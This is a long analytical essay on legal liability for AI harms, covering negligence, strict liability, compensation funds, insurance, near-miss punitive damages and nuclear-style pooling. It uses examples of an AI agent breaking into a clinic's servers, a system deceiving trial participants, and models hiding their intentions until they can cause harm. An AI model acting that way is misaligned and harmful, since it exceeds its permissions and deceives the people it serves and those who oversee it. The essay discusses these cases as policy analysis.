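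Even with these powers, the victim loses control of the case. A fund's managers might avoid suing a large contributor, or a company the government wants to encourage. Letting victims bring the claim themselves if the fund declines would reduce that danger, but it would also bring back some of the litigation the fund was meant to replace.

### The clinic's claim on a fund

Suppose a fund covers injuries caused by any AI agent and 80% of business losses, up to a maximum payment of $1 million. The fund pays the patient's medical costs and lost earnings. It also pays the clinic $1 million of its $2 million loss. A negligence claim would have cost the clinic more than the claim was worth.

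Suppose the developer's agents broke into 20 such clinics in the same way and the fund paid out $20 million. If the law lets the fund recover whatever it paid to victims, the rule against purely economic claims no longer blocks its claim. The fund has to prove only breach and causation, so it has the same 36% chance of winning as the patient would under negligence. It can spend $600,000 on experts to pursue a claim with an expected value of $7.2 million. A 36% chance is also well above the 20% needed to make the developer in the example take the standard precautions.

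If there was only one break-in, the fund's claim for the clinic's $1 million would be worth $360,000, and suing would cost more than that unless the patient's injury was expensive too. A fund concerned only with its finances would pay the clinic and take no further action. The clinic would need the fund to have a duty to investigate and publish its findings in order to learn why the agent broke in.

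## Harms larger than the developer can pay for

A fund can recover its payments from a careless developer only if the developer has the money, and some harms would cost more than any company could pay. According to a proposal on Oxford Law Blogs (2025) for sharing such losses among developers, COVID-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, and an AI system might help somebody spread a worse virus. A company that cannot pay the full damages a court could award is called judgment-proof, and the possibility of this changes how negligence compares with strict liability.

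### Why losses beyond a company's assets don't count

*The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) gives the example of a person with $30,000 who might cause $100,000 of harm. Losing a lawsuit for $100,000 is no worse for this person than losing one for $30,000, so the last $70,000 has no effect on their behaviour. Similarly, an electricity company worth $100 million might build a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars of losses, and spend too little on its safety.

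In the notation of the basic model, a strictly liable developer with assets A minimises x + p(x)A instead of x + p(x)L. It takes no care when its assets are very low, and its care rises gradually as its assets grow. Under negligence, its care jumps to the level the court requires once its assets reach a threshold. Shavell proves that this threshold is lower than the harm the developer might cause, because taking due care frees it from liability altogether.

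### Ramakrishnan's case for negligence

Ramakrishnan uses this result to argue against strict liability for AI catastrophes. Suppose a developer with less than $1 trillion can release a model in a way that carries a 1% risk of $1 trillion of damage, or in a more profitable way that carries a 1% risk of $5 trillion of damage. Under strict liability, either accident would bankrupt the developer, so it chooses the more profitable release. Under negligence, the safer release might persuade a jury that the developer was careful, which could save it from bankruptcy. He adds that a company's lawyers could then tell its board that better testing offers some protection from bankruptcy, an argument he thinks they couldn't make under strict liability. This last claim goes a little too far, because testing that prevents an accident also prevents the resulting bankruptcy under either rule.

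In his more detailed example, a developer with $5 billion of assets could cause a catastrophe costing $200 billion. The risk is 2% without precautions, and the developer can choose a basic, an advanced or a comprehensive safety regime. The table shows the expected totals, with the lowest in each column in bold.

| Safety regime | Cost | Risk | Total for society | Developer's total under strict liability | Under negligence, if courts require the advanced regime | Under negligence, if courts require the comprehensive regime |
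|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $4bn | $100m | $100m | $100m |
| Basic | $10m | 1% | $2.01bn | **$60m** | $60m | **$60m** |
| Advanced | $50m | 0.5% | $1.05bn | $75m | **$50m** | $75m |
| Comprehensive | $200m | 0.1% | **$400m** | $205m | $200m | $200m |

The comprehensive regime would be best for society, but under strict liability the developer buys the basic one, because it can lose at most $5 billion in an accident. Negligence gives a better result than strict liability if courts require the advanced regime, because the developer then spends another $40 million and expected harm falls from $2 billion to $1 billion.

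But a court that applied the Hand formula correctly would require the comprehensive regime, since the extra $150 million prevents $800 million of expected harm. Complying would cost the developer $200 million, while ignoring the court would cost it $60 million, so it would buy the basic regime, as it would under strict liability. Negligence would improve on strict liability here only if the court required less care than the Hand formula does.

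Courts don't usually lower the standard of care because a defendant is short of money, and after a $200 billion disaster a jury is unlikely to think $50 million was enough. If the basic regime would certainly count as careless, the developer buys the advanced one only when that gives it more than a 60% chance of winning the case.

The developer's assets matter at least as much as the liability rule. Assuming courts require the regime in question, a developer buys the advanced regime if it has more than $4 billion under negligence or $8 billion under strict liability. For the comprehensive regime, the thresholds are $30 billion and $37.5 billion. So negligence helps only developers in two fairly narrow ranges, $4 billion to $8 billion and $30 billion to $37.5 billion. It can also do worse than strict liability if courts require only the advanced regime, because a developer with $40 billion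 would then choose that regime under negligence but the comprehensive one under strict liability.

MacMinn (2002), in *On the Judgment Proof Problem*, found that strict liability can even lead to more care than negligence when care costs money. Victims can't claim money already spent on safety, so safety is effectively cheaper for a company that expects that an accident would bankrupt it. This effect is small when the catastrophe is rare. In the example, it reduces the cost of the advanced regime by $250,000.

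Negligence also leaves the victims with nothing from a developer that complied with the court's standard. Under strict liability, they would share about $5 billion, or 2.5 cents for each dollar they lost.

I think Ramakrishnan's argument is sound but limited, and that it counts against the ARCH Act, which would impose strict liability specifically on catastrophes. But the bill would apply from $1 billion of property damage, an amount the largest developers could pay. For harms well beyond their assets, neither strict liability nor negligence leads developers to take anything close to the right amount of care.

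### Compulsory insurance and minimum assets

A judgment-proof company has little reason to buy insurance. If the person with $30,000 bought $100,000 of coverage, 70% of the premium would pay for losses that would otherwise fall on the victims. The law therefore has to require the insurance, as most states do for drivers.

Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, shows how requiring insurance can improve incentives. An uninsured person with $100,000 in assets and a 1% chance of causing $1 million of harm expects to pay $1,000. If the law makes them buy $500,000 of cover, the premium alone is $5,000, so they are more likely to engage in the activity only when it is worthwhile. Cutting the risk by a tenth of a percentage point saves them $100 without insurance, but $500 in premiums with it, provided the insurer can see that they have reduced the risk.

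If the law in Ramakrishnan's example requires $10 billion of insurance and the insurer prices each safety regime accurately, an accident puts $15 billion at stake, including the developer's own assets. Under strict liability, the developer's total cost is $160 million with the basic regime, $125 million with the advanced one and $215 million with the comprehensive one, so the developer chooses the advanced one. The law would have to require more than $32.5 billion of insurance to make the developer choose the comprehensive one. Weil said on the AXRP podcast episode *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* that policies tend to top out at around $10 billion. That would pay for about 1,000 deaths at the $10 million that US agencies use as the value of a life.

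Compulsory insurance can make firms less careful if the insurer cannot observe how much care they take. Shavell points out that a utility worth $200 million may skip extra inspections and staff training if it has to carry a $1 billion policy, because its premium stays the same either way and the insurer pays for an accident. Without the policy, the utility would be risking its own $200 million. Alignment research is probably also hard for an insurer to observe, more like staff training than a sprinkler system.

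A minimum asset requirement avoids this problem because the company keeps its own money at risk. But it also shuts out companies that should operate. For example, a chemical plant might be capable of causing several million dollars of harm but cause only $100,000 on average. It should open if its owner would willingly pay $100,000, but a rule requiring $2 million in assets could stop it. Under a strict asset rule, only a few very rich companies could develop frontier AI.

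### Whether insurers can act as regulators

Some scholars want insurers to do more than pay claims. *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (Weil, 2026) proposes compulsory insurance as an alternative to private auditing. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in the House in July 2026, would require the largest developers to hire licensed organisations to audit how they manage risk. Weil objects that auditors who depend on developers for repeat business will be lenient, as credit-rating agencies were before the 2008 financial crisis. Insurers have a financial reason not to be lenient, because they have to pay the resulting claims.

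He gives the example of Underwriters Laboratories, which began testing electrical equipment in 1894 with the backing of fire insurers. For AI, the government would set the minimum cover and check that insurers were solvent, while the insurers would assess the models. They would base premiums on the computing power used in training, the results of safety tests and how widely the developer deployed the model, and charge more where the evidence was unclear. Policies would run for a year, but a new frontier training run or a decision to publish the weights would trigger a reassessment.

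Insurers can set premiums by assessing a developer's risk directly. The main attraction of this approach is that it doesn't need a long record of claims, as experience rating does. Insurers covered satellite launches before they had a history of satellite losses. An insurer can also demand access to a developer's files before an accident, while a court has to wait until somebody sues.

Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, asks when insurance reduces harm. Insurance always creates some moral hazard, because a company has less reason to be careful when somebody else will pay. Insurers can counteract this with deductibles, inspections, safety conditions and premiums that reflect each customer's risk. They have sometimes also paid for safety research. But they have also underpriced risks to win customers, and encouraged companies to treat safety requirements as a formality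 or hide information.

Trout finds that insurers help most where other pressures to prevent harm are weakest, as with catastrophes that hurt people other than the customer. He places frontier AI in this category, and also points to its race for market share and its overconfident founders. But he doesn't expect the market to produce useful insurance by itself, so he recommends requiring developers to insure against catastrophic risks only, preferably through one specialised insurer that they own jointly. He would also bar a developer from insuring itself through its own subsidiary, because no outsider's money would then be at risk. A broad requirement with low coverage limits would do less good, because customers and ordinary lawsuits already put some pressure on developers to prevent small accidents.

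Trout works for a company that insures AI, though the company did not fund the research. The legal scholars Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff are more sceptical, and draw on the experience of cyber insurance, where insurers struggled for years to tell which security measures worked.

Insurers are also judgment-proof, since one with $10 billion of capital can't pay for a $200 billion loss and so has the same reason as the developer to ignore it. Weil accepts that premiums will not reflect the most extreme risks, and would require insurers to disclose their risk assessments and hold them accountable for false ones. He also argues that precautions against insurable accidents, such as better containment, mostly reduce the extreme risks too. This is plausible for an agent that breaks into servers, but less plausible for a model that behaves well until it has an opportunity to do something much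 worse.

### What insurers covered in 2026

Some insurance for AI already exists. Weil notes that Munich Re has insured the performance of AI models since 2018, and underwriters at Lloyd's of London back policies for losses from chatbot errors. Some cyber insurers have extended their policies to cover security failures caused by AI.

Ordinary business policies, by contrast, increasingly exclude generative AI. In January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard forms for many American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for it. In August, *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) described insurers preparing for wider use of such exclusions. By November they were spreading through both general and professional liability policies, and most customers had not checked whether they were still covered, according to *Why your clients probably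 aren’t covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026).

Many other policies don't mention AI at all. Rosanes (2026), in *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered*, reports that this silence could lead to disputes over claims. The silence also does nothing for safety, since an insurer that never considered the risk cannot have charged careless customers more for it. Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, expects disputes over explicit exclusions soon too. American courts tend to read the phrase "arising out of" broadly, so an exclusion with that wording might remove cover for a loss in which AI played only a small part.

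Insurers still have little evidence about AI losses. A study of 713 incidents and 249 lawsuits found mostly deepfakes and copyright disputes, and companies that merely use AI hardly appeared in it (Sellers, 2026, *Deepfakes and copyright suits are writing AI's first loss history*). Erin Kenneally, whose company wants to supply insurers with better evidence, says standard cyber controls would not have helped in 92% of AI incidents (Hinton, 2026, *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don't Know They've Lost Cover*). If she is right, insurers cannot simply reuse their cyber questionnaires.

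New firms are trying to fill the gap. Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026) reports that Harbor, a San Francisco start-up, plans to monitor all of a customer's agents, block dangerous actions and insure the remaining risk. Harbor had just raised $10 million, enough to pay for five break-ins like the one at the clinic.

For the clinic, an exclusion in the deployer's insurance policy could matter more than the liability rule. If the deployer is a start-up with no assets and its insurance doesn't cover AI, a judgment against it is worth nothing.

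### Punitive damages for near misses

Weil instead proposes that courts charge developers for the risk of harms too large to insure when a smaller accident reveals that risk, because nobody can collect damages after such a catastrophe.

Suppose that when the developer released the clinic's agent, there was a 1 in 10,000 chance that it would cause a $1 trillion catastrophe, so the expected harm was $100 million. There was also a 1 in 100 chance of a smaller accident that would expose the same flaw, and the break-in at the clinic was that accident. The court has to add $10 billion to the clinic's damages to make the developer's expected extra payment equal the expected harm, since 1% of $10 billion is $100 million.

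*How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, a post by Weil, gives the general formula:

S = N × (C<sub>P</sub> / C<sub>T</sub>) × (E<sub>P</sub> / E<sub>A</sub>)

S is the punitive award to one victim, and N is the expected harm for which nobody could ever collect damages. C<sub>P</sub> is the victim's loss, and C<sub>T</sub> is the total ordinary harm, of the kind that can be paid for, that the developer should have expected. The clinic lost $2 million in an accident that had a 1% chance of happening, so C<sub>T</sub> is $20,000. The first ratio, C<sub>P</sub>/C<sub>T</sub>, is therefore 100, and the award is $10 billion.

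The second ratio adjusts for how closely the accident is related to the catastrophe. E<sub>P</sub> is 1 if precautions that halve the risk of this accident also halve the risk of the catastrophe, and 0.2 if they reduce the catastrophe risk by only 10%. E<sub>A</sub> is the average across all the payable harms. A break-in by a disobedient agent should therefore lead to a much larger award than a mistake in a tax return.

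Weil illustrates the idea with an AI system that deceives people into joining a drug trial. A hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm, and the system had a 0.2% chance of causing a $1 trillion catastrophe. He would award them $2 billion in punitive damages, or $20 million each. That amount is right only if an accident of this kind was certain to happen. If the developer had a 90% chance of avoiding it, the award would have to be $20 billion. In an earlier paper, *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (Weil, 2024), he suggests diverting part of such awards into an AI safety fund, which would also avoid giving the victims huge windfalls.

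The legal obstacles are serious. Courts award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, and a developer may have shown neither, though a legislature could abolish that requirement. In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil concedes that there is no precedent for basing punitive damages on injuries that never happened. *TXO v. Alliance* (1993) may be a partial precedent. The US Supreme Court upheld $10 million in punitive damages on top of $19,000 in actual damages, partly because the defendant's scheme could have caused far greater losses. But TXO had acted in bad faith, and the court has become stricter since. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), it said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the victim's loss would be constitutional. The clinic's award would be 5,000 times its loss, and a legislature couldn't remove a constitutional limit.

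Juries would also have to estimate the risk of a catastrophe that did not happen. Weil suggests using safety tests to estimate whether a model could cause a particular catastrophe and how likely it would be to try. He argues that errors don't matter much if juries are as likely to guess too high as too low. But if one expert puts the risk at 1 in 10,000 and another at 1 in a million, the clinic's award is either $10 billion or $100 million, and there is no record of past catastrophes to show which estimate is closer.

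Even a correct award can exceed the developer's assets. Suppose the warning accident has a 1% chance of happening and the correct award is $10 billion. A developer with only $5 billion has an expected payment of $50 million, half of what it should be. The award has its full effect on this developer only if the accident has at least a 2% chance of happening, because the correct award is then no more than $5 billion. In Ramakrishnan's example, where the basic regime leaves $2 billion of expected harm, the chance would have to be at least 40%. Insurance may not help, since California and New York, among other states, do not allow companies to insure against punitive damages.

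Near-miss awards thus work best for dangers that cause frequent small accidents first. Weil acknowledges that they fail if such warnings are unlikely. Many safety researchers worry most about models that could hide their intentions until they were able to do great damage, and these models would give the fewest warnings.

### The nuclear model

Congress faced a similar problem with nuclear power in the 1950s, when private companies hesitated to build reactors because an accident might bankrupt them. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 guaranteed some compensation for victims and capped what the industry had to pay.

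After an accident at a large American reactor, victims first claim on its private insurance of $500 million. This insurance also covers suppliers and anyone else who might be liable, so victims don't have to work out which company was responsible. In a serious accident, operators give up most of their defences, including the argument that they took reasonable care. If claims exceed $500 million, the operators of all large reactors in the country contribute equally for each reactor, up to about $158 million per reactor, according to the Congressional Research Service (2025). With 95 reactors, the two layers total about $15.5 billion. A permitted 5% surcharge brings the total above $16 billion, the figure in the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*. The industry owes nothing beyond that, and Congress decides whether to provide more.

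The American system has never had to pay for a major disaster. The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979 cost insurers about $71 million. In Japan, payments to people affected by the 2011 Fukushima accident have exceeded ¥10 trillion, several times the American limit.

The cap is a subsidy, because the public bears the risk above it without charging the industry a premium. In 1990, Jeffrey Dubin and Geoffrey Rothwell estimated the subsidy at about $22 million a year for each reactor. Anthony Heyes and Catherine Liston-Heyes corrected their method in 1998 and estimated about $2.3 million, and the Congressional Budget Office estimated about $600,000 in 2008. Nearly all the difference comes from assumptions about accidents that have never happened in the United States. A subsidy for AI would be even harder to estimate.

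Shared residual liability, a proposal on Oxford Law Blogs, would apply pooling to AI. Frontier developers would jointly pay whatever damages from a catastrophe the responsible company could not. Victims would recover more, and each developer would have a reason to watch the others.

However, the pool would not increase what the careless developer itself can lose. In Ramakrishnan's example that remains $5 billion, so the developer still prefers the basic regime unless the other members can make it adopt a better one. Five such developers would together have $25 billion at stake, which is enough for them to want the advanced regime, but it would take eight for them to want the comprehensive one. They would also have to inspect each other's models, although they are direct competitors with secrets to protect. Most nuclear operators sell electricity in different places, so they can share safety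 information without losing much business.

In 2024, Weil rejected the Price-Anderson Act as a model for AI. He argued that the law can cap liability for reactor accidents and rely on regulators, who know how to make reactors safe, but that nobody knows how to make a very capable AI system safe. By 2026, he was recommending shared assessments like those on reactors. The two positions are compatible because a legislature can adopt shared assessments without capping liability.

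### Investors and the government as insurers

Investors could cover part of a large loss. Reti and Weil (2026), in *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable*, propose catastrophe bonds like those that cover hurricanes. Investors put money into a separate legal entity, and the developer pays them a high annual return. If a specified disaster happens, the money pays for the damage and the investors lose it. Developers that scored badly on an independent safety index would pay a higher return.

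They estimate that investors would want a return of 10% to 14% a year. If five developers each paid $10 million a year, the bonds could raise about $350 million to $500 million, which is at most 0.25% of the cost of a $200 billion catastrophe. They think the market could grow to $3 billion to $5 billion within years. It is also difficult to define which disasters should trigger a payout. Waiting for a court's decision would be slow, while an automatic trigger, such as an AI system acquiring resources above some threshold, might miss the disaster that happens.

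The government has much more money than any investor. Under the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act, it shares the cost of large terrorist attacks with insurers, up to a total of $100 billion a year. In *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, Trout (2024) proposes that the government also cover AI catastrophes and charge developers for this coverage according to their risk.

In Ramakrishnan's example, the government would cover the $195 billion that the developer couldn't pay. An accurate fee would be $1.95 billion with the basic regime, $975 million with the advanced one and $195 million with the comprehensive one. Adding these fees to the developer's costs under strict liability gives $2.01 billion, $1.05 billion and $400 million, which match the total costs to society. The developer therefore chooses the comprehensive regime, a result that none of the other remedies achieved at realistic levels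 of insurance. The fee works because the developer pays it before any accident, while it still has the money.

The scheme depends on setting the fee correctly. Trout would survey experts, including the developers' own, and pay them using a method called the Bayesian Truth Serum. Each expert gives an answer and predicts what the others will say, and earns more for answers that prove more common than the group predicted. Under certain assumptions, experts then earn the most by answering honestly. But honest experts can still be wrong, and a developer's staff would have much more to gain from a lower fee than from a survey payment. Weil's argument against taxing AI risk also applies here, because nobody can measure in advance how much danger a particular release adds.

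### When nobody is left to sue

Liability affects a developer only through what the developer expects to pay. If a catastrophe killed everyone, or left no working courts, nobody would collect damages. For that part of the risk, it makes no difference whether the law requires proof of carelessness, a defect or only causation.

The people who run the developer would also die if AI caused human extinction, which gives them some reason for caution. But as Weil says in the AXRP interview, their own deaths matter less to them than the deaths of eight billion people should. At $10 million a life, extinction would be a loss of $80 quadrillion, so even a one in a million chance of it represents $80 billion of expected harm, not counting future generations. A court could award damages for that risk only after a smaller accident that revealed it, and the award would bankrupt almost any company.

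In some less extreme cases, the victims survive but have no useful claim. *The limits of liability* (Weil, 2024) mentions election interference, which rarely injures anyone in a way that a court would compensate. Victims may also be unable to collect a judgment from a foreign developer that has no assets in their country, or a government that used the AI system may be immune from lawsuits.

Shavell considers two other remedies for injurers with too few assets for liability to deter them. The first is criminal liability, since managers who would gamble with a company's assets may be less willing to risk prison. But the worst catastrophes could leave no working courts to hear a prosecution or a victim's claim, so for these the crime would have to be the dangerous release itself. The second is safety regulation, which can also apply before anyone is hurt but is limited by what the regulator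 knows. A developer that follows the rules also pays nothing for the risk that remains, so its incentive to release is still too strong.

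## Effects on testing, disclosure and alignment research

Regulators, insurers and courts know less about a model than the company that trained it, so they depend on that company to look for dangers and report what it finds. The threat of a lawsuit can give the company a reason not to look for those dangers.

### When a test becomes evidence

Testing an agent can produce evidence against its developer, and a developer that never runs the tests has no such results to hand over. Suppose the developer of the clinic's agent had run it through 10,000 simulated tasks before release and seen it break into a server in three of them. In an American lawsuit, the clinic's lawyers could demand the results, and the developer could no longer call the break-in unforeseeable. If the agent used the same method in the tests and at the clinic, the results would help prove it was the intruder. A jury might also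 decide that releasing the agent anyway was reckless and add punitive damages.

Ramakrishnan points out that this problem has also arisen in lawsuits over toxic substances. In 1935, the president of an American asbestos company wrote to another company's lawyer that "the less said about asbestos, the better off we are". Lawyers for sick workers obtained the letter in the 1970s and used it to seek punitive damages.

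Ramakrishnan thinks the problem may be worse in AI. Federal agencies can order tests of chemicals, cars and consumer goods, but no comparable system covers AI models, and most of the people who understand the newest models work for the companies that build them.

Developers still have good reasons to test, since customers want agents that follow instructions. In 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic searched their records for break-ins and disclosed what they found, although each disclosure gave possible claimants evidence. But those incidents did little damage, so the companies risked fairly little by admitting them. The disclosures are much weaker evidence of what a company would do if it found signs that its model had killed someone.

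### The same test under each regime

Suppose an agent has a 20% chance of having a flaw that would cause an expected $10 million of harm. The developer can test for the flaw for $200,000 and, if it is there, patch it for $1 million, which reduces the expected harm to $4 million. Testing, and patching if necessary, costs an expected $400,000 and prevents $1.2 million of expected harm, so it is worth doing.

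Victims can prove causation for 40% of the harm without the test results and 90% with them. Under negligence, a jury has a 70% chance of finding that a developer who skipped the test was careless. The table shows what the developer expects to pay, including for the test and the patch, with the cheaper choice in bold.

| Regime | No test | Test, and patch if needed |
|---|---|---|
| Strict liability, results kept out of court | $0.80m | **$0.72m** |
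| Strict liability, results used in court | **$0.80m** | $1.12m |
| Negligence, jury sees the test as diligence (10% chance of losing on breach) | $0.56m | **$0.47m** |
| Negligence, jury sees a knowing release (80% chance) | **$0.56m** | $0.98m |
| No-fault fund, levy by market share (25%) | **$0.50m** | $0.60m |
| No-fault fund, levy based 60% on own record | $1.40m | **$0.96m** |

Under strict liability, a developer gets no credit for diligence, so test results can only hurt it in court. The possibility of punitive damages would discourage testing further. Ramakrishnan therefore doubts that switching from negligence to strict liability would solve the problem. The switch would remove the question of breach, but it would make evidence of causation more damaging to the developer, and juries would still award more for pain and suffering against a company that looked guilty.

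Liability rules can affect a developer's decision whether to publish a model's weights. If the developer runs the model on its own servers, its logs may show that a criminal used the model in an attack. If anyone can download the model, victims will struggle to prove which model the criminal used. The developer is therefore more likely to escape liability if it chooses the more dangerous kind of release. Under negligence, a jury might hold that choice against the developer, which offsets some of this advantage, but strict liability has no such offset.

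Under negligence, running the test can lower or raise the developer's liability, depending on how a jury interprets the record. In the example, the developer runs the test only if it thinks the chance of then being found in breach of its duty of care is below 22%. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) argues that thorough safety records reduce a responsible developer's exposure to liability. It cites research in the nuclear industry, where judges, lawyers and insurers said that good risk-management records could do this. The argument is plausible for a developer that acted on what it found, but much less reassuring for one that found a danger nobody knew how to remove and released the model anyway.

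Under a no-fault fund that never sues, a developer's test results do not expose it to liability. But if the fund is financed by a levy based on market share, a developer with a quarter of the market keeps only a quarter of the savings from preventing injuries. Basing the levy on each developer's own injury record makes testing worthwhile. However, the fund's administrators must then identify whose agent caused each injury, which gives developers a reason to keep poor logs.

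### What lawsuits bring to light

During the 1990s, some doctors' organisations lobbied for strict liability for medical malpractice, although it would have made patients' claims easier to win. In *An Information-Production Theory of Liability Rules*, Jacob and Shapira (2022) attribute this to doctors' concern for their reputations, which insurance can't repair after a finding of negligence, even though it pays the damages. A strict liability case mainly establishes what happened, while a negligence case also examines how and why, and whether other doctors would have done better, which future patients want to know.

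Some scholars conclude that negligence may suit some new and dangerous technologies better than strict liability does, because buyers can use evidence from lawsuits to avoid careless companies. Even cases that settle can produce such evidence. For example, the *Chicago Tribune* used documents from settled lawsuits to expose dangerous cribs and car seats.

Their main example from a new technology is less convincing. After a driver using Tesla's Autopilot died in 2016, news reports blamed the car's cameras and Tesla's shares fell 3%. Seven months later, the federal road safety regulator reported that it had found no defect, and coverage became much more favorable to Tesla. But that information came from a regulator, not a lawsuit. An inquiry into fault can also mislead buyers if its scope is too narrow. Later in 2017, a second federal agency concluded that Autopilot's design had allowed the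 driver to stop paying attention for too long, which is close to the winning argument in *Benavides*.

The argument is also weaker when the harm falls on third parties. Jacob and Shapira acknowledge that companies' share prices fall sharply when they cheat customers but only slightly when they harm strangers, as polluters do. For example, a business that wants market data may not care much that its supplier's AI agent once broke into a clinic's computer systems.

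Ramakrishnan accepts that negligence suits reveal more, but he defends his malfunction doctrine, which would make some of that investigation unnecessary. He thinks it unfair to make people with good claims pay for an investigation that mostly benefits the public. Their lawyers will often investigate anyway, because punitive damages depend on what they find. Lawyers would still have that incentive under strict liability, but a no-fault fund that barred lawsuits would remove it, and investigation would then depend on the fund having its own investigators.

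### Evidence from medicine, manufacturing and aviation

Developers often warn that liability will stop them from innovating. The best evidence on this comes from medical devices. Galasso and Luo (2024), in *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, followed 45 leading device makers from 1995 to 2020. Mass litigation over a type of device lasted about seven years on average, and during that time the company being sued was about 40% less likely to apply to sell a new device of that type. The likelihood also fell for its competitors, but by less.

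But new applications recovered soon after the litigation ended, other types of device were unaffected, and the companies filed as many patents as before. The devices they introduced during and after the litigation were also safer, judging by reports of deaths and injuries. For AI, this suggests that lawsuits over chatbots for teenagers would not necessarily slow the development of coding agents. The comparison is imperfect because the same model may power both products, and seven years covers many generations of models.

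Liability did more damage when it reached suppliers. In 1990 a maker of jaw implants went bankrupt, and patients sued DuPont, which had supplied the polymer. Large suppliers then began to withdraw from the whole implant market, a tiny part of their business. *When does product liability risk chill innovation?* (Galasso and Luo, 2019) found that patents for other kinds of implant fell 36% relative to patents for other medical devices. Patents for polymers did not fall significantly. In 1998 Congress exempted suppliers that had no part in designing or making the implants, and implant patents recovered over the following years.

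An AI developer also supplies many industries, and it might refuse to serve hospitals if doing so led to too many lawsuits. Galasso and Luo mention AI as a field where this could happen. But unlike DuPont, which did not design the implants, an AI developer can retrain its model. An exemption like the one Congress gave suppliers would remove liability from the company best placed to prevent an alignment failure.

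Liability can also increase demand for safer products. *Tort Reform and Innovation* (Galasso and Luo, 2017) studied American states that limited the liability of doctors and other health care providers. Medical device patents fell afterwards, especially in fields where patients were most likely to sue. An earlier draft estimated a fall of about 14% for medical instruments in states that capped damages for pain and suffering. Doctors who fear lawsuits seem to want equipment that prevents mistakes. Deployers who had to pay for their agents' accidents might likewise prefer better-aligned models. However, patents are a rough measure of innovation, and the reforms had no apparent effect on the number of top-quality inventions.

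In *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation*, Viscusi and Moore (1993) found that liability costs at the average level raised manufacturers' research spending relative to sales by 15%, but that very high costs reduced it. The study compared large American companies in the 1980s, and some may have paid more for insurance because they were developing riskier products. It also didn't separate safety research from other research, a distinction that matters for frontier AI developers because they already spend heavily on research and the important question is what kind they do.

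The aviation evidence is mostly about users. In 1994 Congress ended manufacturers' liability for small aircraft more than 18 years old. *Product Liability and Moral Hazard* (Helland and Tabarrok, 2008) compared aircraft on either side of that limit, in a sample of 20,000 observed from 1982 to 2003. Once owners could no longer sue the manufacturer, the probability of an accident fell by about 11%. Tabarrok's 2013 Marginal Revolution post, *Aviation, Liability Law, and Moral Hazard*, gives the published version's figure as 13.6%. Pilots flew less at night and seem to have taken more precautions, such as filing flight plans.

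The manufacturers had built the aircraft decades earlier and could not change them, so the researchers could isolate the effect on pilots. The finding therefore doesn't show that manufacturers became more careful when their liability fell. A user who gives an agent a credit card might similarly watch it more closely if nobody else would pay for its mistakes, but the clinic had no control over the agent. Unlike the aircraft manufacturers, a developer that runs its own model can keep improving it, so ending its liability could do much more harm than it did in aviation.

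Liability may also keep old and dangerous products in use. *Strict Product Liability and Safety* (Nelson and Drews, 2008) reports that aircraft makers' liability costs rose by 775% between 1976 and 1986, and attributes a 90% fall in sales of new aircraft to this increase. Owners kept flying older planes, which raised the accident rate by an estimated 25% to 35%. High fuel prices and interest rates also hurt sales, so liability probably does not explain the whole fall. But a liability rule that delayed a safer AI model could do similar harm by leaving customers with the old one.

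### Which alignment work each regime pays for

Some alignment work fixes frequent, obvious failures, such as agents deleting the wrong files. Developers have an incentive to make these fixes under strict liability, under negligence if a victim can name the missing precaution, and under a no-fault fund if each developer's levy depends on its own record. Customers would demand most of them anyway. But a developer may reduce recorded failures rather than actual ones, as some employers seem to do with workplace injuries. A model trained only against the failures people notice may also learn to make less noticeable ones.

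Other work aims to prevent rare and severe failures, such as a model that behaves well in tests but later causes harm when it gets the chance. Strict liability rewards this work up to the limit of the developer's assets. Negligence rewards it only if a court would recognise the missing precaution, and a claims record provides almost no information about it. Fear of lawsuits also damages testing most in this area. A document showing that engineers suspected their model of hiding its intentions could be ruinous in court, and the company may never be rewarded for investigating. The risk-based government fee that Trout proposes could reward such work, if officials could assess it.

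The third kind is basic research that competitors can also use, such as a way to read a model's intentions from its internal calculations. Suppose five developers of equal size each cause $5 million of expected harm a year, and a $6 million research project would reduce that to $3 million each. The project would prevent $10 million of harm. Under strict liability, a developer that paid for the project alone would save only $2 million, so no developer would fund it. A fund with a levy by market share has the same result, because that developer would pay a fifth of the industry's bill and save a fifth of the $10 million.

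A negligence rule might discourage developers from publishing their research. Once a developer publishes a method that works, courts may expect everyone to use it, including the developer itself in products where it is expensive. But publishing would also put pressure on competitors to adopt the method.

Any of these regimes therefore also needs joint funding by the industry or, as Weil recommends, prizes and public money. In the example, each developer could contribute $1.2 million to the project and save $2 million. A no-fault fund could also spend part of its levy on research, since it would pay out less if the research succeeded.

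### Giving developers a reason to look

A legislature could require the tests. In the example, a developer that has found the flaw saves money by patching it under strict liability, under either levy, and under negligence, since a jury would be unlikely to excuse it for leaving a known flaw alone. Regulation therefore needs to require only the tests, except under a flat tax like the one on vaccines, where the regulator would have to require the patch as well.

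A developer can run a required test half-heartedly. Independent evaluators would help, but Ramakrishnan warns that they depend on developers for access to models, and that many of their staff used to work for those developers and may still own shares in them. A law guaranteeing access would reduce that dependence.

California's Senate Bill 53 requires developers of frontier models to report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. But losing control of a model counts only if it causes death or injury, so the break-in at the Medicare portal would probably not have qualified. Under a wider duty, more victims would learn what had happened to them and more would sue. Between 1999 and 2019, the FDA kept reports of problems with about 100 types of medical device out of its public database. Galasso and Luo found that whether reports were public substantially affected the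 likelihood of litigation.

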